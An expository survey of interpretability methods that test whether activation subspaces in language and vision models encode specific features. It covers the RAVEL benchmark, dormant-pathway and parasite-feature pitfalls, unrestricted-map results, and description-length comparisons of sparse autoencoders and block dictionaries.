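*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether a swap changes only the intended attribute. It covers five kinds of entity, including cities, verbs and Nobel laureates, each with at least four attributes. For example, a researcher copies the contents of the proposed continent subspace from a text about Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of". The model should then answer "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French" after the same swap.

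The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended. The Iso score is the share of answers about other attributes that stay correct. The benchmark averages the two. These are some of the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
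| The same, trained on both scores | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Huang and colleagues generally used prompts that the model answers correctly, so an intervention that changed nothing would score near 0 on Cause and near 100% on Iso, averaging about 50%. Copying the whole activation would also average about 50% if it always transferred the target attribute and always changed the others. Its actual average was 40.5%, so it transferred the target at most 81% of the time. The swap transfers only what later layers read from that position, and the model may also get information about the city from elsewhere in the prompt.

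The best methods are therefore only somewhat better than doing nothing. Ordinary distributed alignment search trains only for the Cause score, and intervening on the subspace it found for continent also changed a city's time zone 62% of the time. Training on both scores greatly reduced such side effects.

On the same benchmark, Cause generally rose and Iso fell as subspaces grew from about 1% of the available dimensions to about half. The version trained on both scores did well with 4% of the dimensions, or about 164 out of 4,096. A researcher who enlarges a subspace because a claim failed with a smaller one will usually get a lower Iso score, even if there is no set limit on k.

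All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language, and latitude from longitude. Engels and colleagues had used latitude and longitude as their example of a feature that splits into two independent parts. Because methods with different training objectives had trouble with the same pairs, the difficulty probably lies in how Llama 2 represents cities rather than in any one method.

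But other attributes shouldn't always stay fixed. A city's country determines its continent, so changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia. A model that kept Paris in Europe would have a better Iso score but would represent the world less coherently. Before testing exclusion, researchers have to decide which concepts a subspace should exclude and which should change along with it.

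The benchmark also lists only six attributes for a city, so a subspace could contain the city's population or climate without affecting the score. Guerner and colleagues' containment condition needs no list, because it covers anything that changes the next word, but it misses information that the model uses only later in the text.

### Swaps that work through a dormant direction

A small subspace can pass a swap test even if the network never uses it for the concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that a swap can activate a normally dormant pathway and so change the output as if it had changed the concept.

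For example, suppose one coordinate is −1 in singular sentences and 1 in plural ones, but no later layer uses it. A second coordinate is always 0 in ordinary text, but raising it above 0.5 makes the model write a plural verb. The model's real mechanism for grammatical number uses neither coordinate.

Copying either coordinate alone from a plural sentence to a singular one has no effect, because the first is disconnected from the output and the second is 0 in both sentences. Copying the component along the diagonal between the two axes makes the model write a plural verb. The singular activation is (−1, 0) and the plural one is (1, 0), so their projections onto the diagonal differ by (1, 1). Adding this difference to the singular activation gives (0, 1).

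Copying the whole plane would give (1, 0) and again have no effect. A line can therefore pass a swap test that a larger subspace containing it fails. This can't happen with storage, because a larger subspace always holds at least as much information. Researchers can check a swap result by enlarging the subspace and seeing whether the effect remains.

Makelov and colleagues concluded that swapping subspaces needs supporting evidence, not that it is useless. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argued that a swap isn't suspect merely because part of it lies in directions that later layers ignore, since genuine features can have such parts too.

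The "cat" and "happy" features illustrate the reply. The arrow for "cat" is (1, 0), and the probe that reads it is (1, −1). The arrow is the sum of (0.5, −0.5), which the probe detects, and (0.5, 0.5), which it doesn't detect because that part is perpendicular to the probe. So even a genuine arrow can have a part that its probe doesn't detect. The "cat" case differs from the dormant pathway in the part that later layers read. For "cat", this part changes whenever cats appear in ordinary text, but in the dormant pathway it is always 0 until someone intervenes.

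### Unrestricted maps

Distributed alignment search rotates an activation before swapping its coordinates, and a rotation is a linear map. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, given a few further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed.
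- Different inputs always have different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers.

The second assumption allows the map to distinguish each input and label it with the values the algorithm would compute. Swapping some of these labels usually produces a combination that no real input has. The map can send that combination to any activation, and the third assumption guarantees that some activation produces the answer the algorithm predicts. The resulting match between the network and the algorithm reflects how the map was built rather than how the network works.

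The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear. With non-linear maps, it reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

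The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own and approached 100% only at the end of training, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues felt that this favoured the linear hypothesis but could not justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.

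This triviality is different from the one that comes from dimension. When a subspace is the whole space, a swap transfers the concept because it transfers everything, and checking the other concepts shows that they changed too. This happens whatever map is used, because converting both activations into new coordinates, copying every coordinate and converting back gives the source's activation.

An unrestricted map can work with a small subspace and keep the other variables fixed, because it can send each new combination wherever the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues got over 80% accuracy by swapping only eight coordinates in a network with random weights and 16 units per layer. Limiting k and testing for side effects therefore don't restore content to the hypothesis if the map is unrestricted, just as limiting the map to rotations doesn't help if k = d and nobody tests for side effects.

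Testing on new cases does help guard against an unrestricted map. When the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, the learned non-linear map did badly. It had apparently memorised facts about particular names, as probes do in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this kind of generalisation central to their answer. They place the theorem in a philosophical tradition that includes Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that on a loose enough definition almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even if the map is very complicated, since the map lets someone control the network. But they think the algorithm explains the network's behaviour only if it helps predict what the network will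 do with new inputs.

They also write that even multi-layer reversible networks could not learn the maps that Sutter and colleagues had proved to exist. This is too strong, because the learned non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer for the algorithm that checks both pairs separately. The claim does hold for the algorithm that copies the first object before comparing the pairs, where accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map.

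### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found that linear maps can also produce false matches. A "parasite feature" combines two directions that are unrelated in the model's normal operation. One separates inputs by some property, and the other changes the output. Unlike in Makelov and colleagues' example, neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant.

Their first test used a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". Suppose an activation's first coordinate is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The second coordinate controls the verb, which is plural when that coordinate is above 0 and singular when it is below 0. All the subjects are singular, so "man" is at (−1, −1) and "woman" is at (1, −1).

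A rotation reads and writes along the same direction. If that direction makes an angle θ with the first axis, copying the component along it from "woman" to "man" raises the second coordinate by 2 cos θ sin θ. This is at most 1, so the result can reach the boundary between singular and plural but not cross it. A general linear map can read along one direction and write along another. It can read the gender difference of 2 from the first coordinate and write it along (1, 1), which moves "man" to (1, 1), well into the plural region.

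The example suggests why rotations are less vulnerable than other linear maps, though not immune. Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that parasite features exist for invertible linear maps under fairly mild conditions, and for rotations under stricter ones. The main condition is that each group of inputs is tightly clustered, because the map has to stretch the gap between the groups far enough to cross the output boundary, and it stretches the differences within each group by the same factor.

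In the experiments, adding a small linear step on only two coordinates to the rotation was enough to make the subject's gender control the verb's number in the language model Pythia-1B. Rotations alone had a much weaker effect. This result wouldn't mislead anyone, because the model doesn't follow the invented rule without an intervention.

Their second case is more worrying, because researchers had considered the feature plausible. When Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers, it might store whether to carry a 1 into the tens column. If it does, copying the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a feature in an earlier benchmark, but with the extra linear step, the swaps worked well in many layers.

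To see what the map captured, the researchers moved activations to points all over the two-dimensional plane. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but all lay in a region where the model's answer stayed the same. The answer changed by 10 only when activations moved along the other diagonal. For real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions where the model wrote singular and plural verbs.

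Removing the plane lowered the model's accuracy on additions from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore hardly needs this plane to add, although Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The result also does not rule out a genuine carry feature elsewhere in the model, perhaps one encoded non-linearly.

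## Economy of description

If we divide activations into features, we can describe an activation by naming its active features and giving each one's position in its own subspace, instead of listing all d coordinates. If this description takes fewer bits than the full list, the division captures some structure in the activations. Otherwise, the subspaces are just another set of axes. Researchers often call such a short description compact, a use of the word unrelated to compactness in topology.

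### Counting the bits

Suppose a dictionary has m blocks, each a subspace of b dimensions, and an activation is a sum of points in s of them. Naming one block out of m takes log₂ m bits. Giving a position within the block takes b coordinates, at q bits each. The activation therefore costs

s(log₂ m + bq)

bits, compared with dq bits for the full list. With d = 1,000 and q = 8, the full list costs 8,000 bits. Here are some alternatives:

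| Code | Labels | Coordinates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 active blocks of width 2, out of 10,000 | 664 | 800 | 1,464 |
| 100 active single directions, out of 20,000 | 1,429 | 800 | 2,229 |
| 50 active blocks of width 20, out of 10,000 | 664 | 8,000 | 8,664 |
| One block of width 1,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

The first two codes both use 100 coordinates, but the code with two-dimensional blocks is shorter because one label covers two coordinates. The block that fills the layer needs no label because it is the only option, but it needs all 1,000 coordinates, so it does not shorten the description.

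The claim that a layer has a short description can be false. If the 1,000 coordinates were independent and each of their 256 possible values were equally common, any lossless code would need at least 8,000 bits on average.

Being shorter than the full list is a weak requirement. A description with one active block out of 10,000 would still be 3 bits shorter if that block had width 998. Comparing rival descriptions and preferring the shortest is more informative.

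These comparisons assume that every code reconstructs the activation equally well. Otherwise, a code could use just 29 bits by sending a single plane, even though this would lose most of the activation.

### The price of the dictionary

The formula also leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, without which the receiver can't decode anything. Specifying a plane in 1,000 dimensions takes 2 × 998 = 1,996 numbers, while specifying the whole space takes none. A dictionary of 10,000 planes therefore takes about 20 million numbers, or 160 million bits at 8 bits each.

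Coding an activation with the planes saves 6,536 bits, so the total savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 24,400 activations. For a dataset of 10,000 activations, the planes use 17,432 bits per activation, including the dictionary, and the full list uses fewer. For a million activations, the dictionary adds only 160 bits to each.

Some studies deliberately leave the autoencoder's parameters out of the description length. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), for example, treats the parameters as shared across activations and counts only the code for each activation. This is reasonable when the dictionary is fixed and there is a lot of data, but it removes the penalty on very large dictionaries.

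Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, run into this problem. They treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to a friend, and their formula is the one above with b = 1. An SAE for GPT-2 with 65 active directions out of 25,000, at 7 bits each, costs about 1,405 bits per token. Listing the 768 coordinates costs 5,376. (The SAE's reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance, so the errors are not equal.)

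Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Naming an entry takes 1,999 bits and giving its strength takes 7, for a total of 2,006. They report 13,993 because they multiply these numbers, although their own formula adds them. With the correct figure, a description using this dictionary of about 10⁶⁰² entries is much shorter than the list of coordinates, and only the number of bits needed to specify the dictionary itself rules it out.

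### Seven days or one circle

Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle and the intensity of the feature varies over a fixed range. If we treat the days as seven directions, naming the day takes log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits and giving its intensity takes 8 bits, for a total of 10.8. If we treat them as one plane, the two coordinates take 16 bits. The code for the plane is longer because it can describe every point in the plane, and most of those points never occur.

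The advantage shrinks as the number of angles grows. With 256 angles to tell apart, naming one takes 8 bits, so both codes take 16 bits. With more than 256, the plane code is shorter.

The weekday circle is close to an irreducible two-dimensional feature by the indices of Engels and colleagues, but the shorter code here splits it into seven features. The shorter code can also combine features that they separate. Engels and colleagues split latitude from longitude, but if the two are always active together, coding them as one block out of 10,000 takes 13.3 + 16 = 29.3 bits, while coding them as two directions requires two labels and takes at least 42.6 bits.

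Including the dictionary changes the weekday result again. In 1,000 dimensions, seven unrelated directions take 6,993 numbers to specify and a plane takes 1,996. Specifying the plane and then the seven angles within it takes 2,003 numbers. Each activation still takes only 10.8 bits, so this description is shorter than the one with seven unrelated directions however much data there is, and shorter than the plane alone once the data contain 11 mentions of a day. Gupta and colleagues found a similar structure, with seven separate lines in a shared plane.

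### Short codes and sparse codes

SAE training rewards sparsity, but a sparse code is not necessarily a short one. Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with two independent yes-or-no features. Suppose these are "plural" and "past", each present in half of all sentences. Coding them separately takes 1 bit each.

An SAE could instead learn three features that never occur together: "plural only", "past only" and "both". This dictionary is sparser, with an average of 0.75 features active instead of 1. But each of the three features is present a quarter of the time and takes 0.81 bits to describe, so the total is 2.43 bits, compared with 2 for the original two features. If plural and past always occurred together, a single combined feature would give a shorter description, at 1 bit instead of 2.

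Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The shortest description used features that looked like pen strokes. Codes with more active features used small dots and fragments, and codes with fewer used nearly complete digits, much like memorised examples.

The usual training penalty, which adds up the strengths of the active features, can also favour splitting a circle. A point at 45 degrees on a circle of radius 1 has the coordinates (0.71, 0.71), so representing it with two perpendicular directions takes a total strength of 1.41. A third direction that points at it needs a strength of only 1, and adding that direction does not itself increase the penalty.

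*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studied how far this splitting can go. SAEs trained on a circle of fixed radius kept improving as they covered it with dozens of directions, and SAEs trained on hollow spheres in more dimensions could use at least 10,000. In a simulation where the most common feature could be split this way, an SAE with 100 million directions found only 3 million features because most of its directions went to that one feature.

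When the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, however, adding directions stopped improving the SAEs after about two per dimension, one for each sign. This is probably because a direction is active only when the activation's component along it exceeds a threshold, and no fixed threshold selects a narrow slice at every radius. For example, a threshold of 0.9 selects points within 26 degrees of the direction at radius 1, but within 63 degrees at radius 2.

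Michaud and colleagues consider a varying radius more realistic, and the cone that Engels and colleagues saw in the weekday activations supports this. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste many directions in this way. In SAEs for the language model Gemma 2, they found few directions with a nearly identical neighbour. In the SAE they examined closely, the neighbours in these pairs were never active, so the pairs were not dividing up a circle.

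### Dictionaries of blocks

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved how many single directions it takes to replace a block. Suppose a feature has r dimensions and its values fill a patch of its subspace at distance t from the origin. If only one direction may be active at a time and the error must stay below ε, the number of directions needed is at least proportional to

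(t/ε)^(r−1).

Halving the error doubles the number of directions needed for a circle and quadruples it for a sphere in three dimensions. Only r directions are needed if all r can be active at once. The result doesn't apply to the seven days of the week, which are separate points and don't fill a patch.

This growth is less dramatic when measured in bits. Doubling the number of directions adds one bit to each label, and halving the error of one more coordinate also takes one bit. The code for each activation is therefore about as long with many directions as with a block, but the dictionary is much larger. For a sphere and an error of about 1/256, it needs tens of thousands of directions, while a block needs three axes.

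Dalili and Mahdavi's autoencoder learns blocks and penalises those that use many dimensions. In Mistral 7B, they compared the parts of each dictionary that responded to names of months. Two blocks accounted for 67% of the total strength in the block dictionary, while 12 directions accounted for 28% in an ordinary SAE. One of the blocks contained all the months in a ring, in calendar order. On GPT-2, with matched budgets, a few of the block dictionary's coordinates also identified members of a concept family more accurately, but the block dictionary had worse reconstructions. Because the reconstruction errors were unequal, this doesn't establish that blocks give a shorter description.

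Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, made the comparison at equal error. They trained dictionaries with blocks of 1 to 32 dimensions on DINOv3, a vision model. Wider blocks always improved reconstruction, so reconstruction alone could not determine the best width. They therefore used a description length that includes both terms missing from the simple formula. The first is the length needed to encode what the blocks leave unexplained, until every dictionary reaches the same error. The second is each activation's share of the length needed to encode the dictionary.

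To choose how much error to allow, they made the activations coarser until the model's performance suffered. Losing 20% of the variance hardly affected image classification or segmentation, but depth estimation got worse after losing more than about 10%.

With a 20% tolerance, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest description in a version whose blocks have perpendicular axes. In a version with fewer constraints, the best width was one to three dimensions. The best width also fell as the number of blocks increased. Fel and colleagues caution that the differences near the minimum were small, and rely only on the general result that blocks of moderate width do better than single directions.

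Fel and colleagues also measured how many dimensions of each block the activations used. When blocks had up to 16 dimensions, the average "stable rank" levelled off near three, so they conclude that the model's features are roughly three-dimensional. But stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. By another of their measures, effective rank, blocks of width 16 used about ten dimensions in two of the three versions. The figure of three therefore depends on how much variation a dimension must have to count.

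*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested the method on artificial data whose true features were known. Each data point was the sum of four features from a set of 128, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and spirals. The best-matching block reproduced a feature with an average R² of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for the best-matching SAE direction. Grouping the SAE's directions after training raised its score to 0.65, or 0.59 when some features tended to occur together.

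Some features still split across two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. The features that split varied with the random starting point, so the splits were not a property of the data. Giving every block three dimensions also caused up to three unrelated straight-line features to share a block.

Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to give different features different widths by mixing one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks, including a version that penalised each block in proportion to its width. Every version failed, usually because one width came to dominate during training. They calculated that the mixture would have reconstructed the data better than blocks of equal width if each feature had been assigned to a suitable block. Training never found that assignment, so a method can miss a better description that its own dictionary allows.

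### Dividing up the whole space

Huang and Hahn's division of activation space into perpendicular subspaces is also a form of economy, measured in bits rather than labels. Their method rotates the space to shorten the distances between nearest neighbours, which they argue reflect entropy, the average number of bits an ideal code needs. A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole activation, so bringing neighbours closer means that describing the subspaces one at a time takes fewer bits.

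At one layer of GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn obtained 13 subspaces of 32 to 128 dimensions. They tested them with texts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should continue with a number above 32. Replacing the contents of one 64-dimensional subspace with those from a text about 1701 lowered the probability of a valid year by 30 percentage points. Doing the same with any other subspace lowered it by no more than about 5 points.

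They recognised that a very large subspace could distort their score for how concentrated such effects are. If one subspace took up most of the layer and the rest were tiny, nearly every effect would fall in the large one. They therefore also calculated the score after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension, and again after dividing by its variance.

The principle behind Huang and Hahn's method does not limit dimension either. Describing several subspaces separately never takes fewer bits than describing them together with an ideal code, so a single subspace that fills the layer always gives the shortest possible description. Only the threshold for merging keeps the method from combining all the subspaces into one.

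### What the bit count depends on

An ideal code for the whole space needs few bits because its codebook can list every activation. In the four-dimensional example, naming one of the 28 kinds of sentence takes 4.8 bits, the same as naming the weekday, number and tense separately (2.8 + 1 + 1). If plural sentences were always in the past tense and singular ones in the present, the joint code would take 3.8 bits.

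The drawback of the joint code is its long codebook. Twenty independent yes-or-no features need 40 entries if we list their values separately, and over a million if we list every combination. An economy test therefore excludes the whole space only if it counts the length of the codebook or, like the simple formula, requires a fixed number of bits for every coordinate. Without such a rule, the whole space does at least as well as any other division.

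The result also depends on precision. At 8 bits per coordinate, describing the days of the week took fewer bits with seven directions than with a plane. At 2 bits per coordinate, the plane takes 4 bits and the directions take 4.8. Ayonrinde and colleagues first fix the acceptable error, then lower the precision until the error reaches it, so the chosen error determines the precision.

Most of these methods measure error by squared distance, which favours high-variance directions. In Fel and colleagues' calculation, a direction with variance σ² takes about ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits to encode, where δ is the tolerance, and almost none if σ² is well below δ. The code then omits that direction, even if the next layer multiplies it by a large weight and the output depends on it.

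*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes a network's layer and an SAE as solving different compression problems. The layer has to preserve what the task needs, while the SAE has to preserve the activation as measured by squared distance. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the error tolerance to apply to the model's prediction loss instead, which would count a direction that is small but important to the prediction.

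The network does not necessarily use the shortest code, even with the right measure of error. A layer holds d numbers for every activation, no matter how short a description of them could be, and a longer code may be easier for the next layer to read.

Curve detectors in the image model InceptionV1 are neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations. An orientation is a single angle, so one number is enough to describe it. Fel and colleagues found that one block covered all the orientations, but 89% of the block's variation was spread over three planes, or six dimensions in total. As a curve made one full turn, the activations circled once in the first plane, twice in the second and three times in the third.

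A code for the angle alone would be much shorter than one for six coordinates. But some curve detectors respond the same way to a curve and to its 180-degree rotation, and Fel and colleagues conclude that these neurons read the second plane, where that rotation makes no difference. If that is right, the network uses dimensions that the shortest description would leave out. Testing this conclusion would require intervening on that plane, because code length depends only on the activations, not on how later layers use them.
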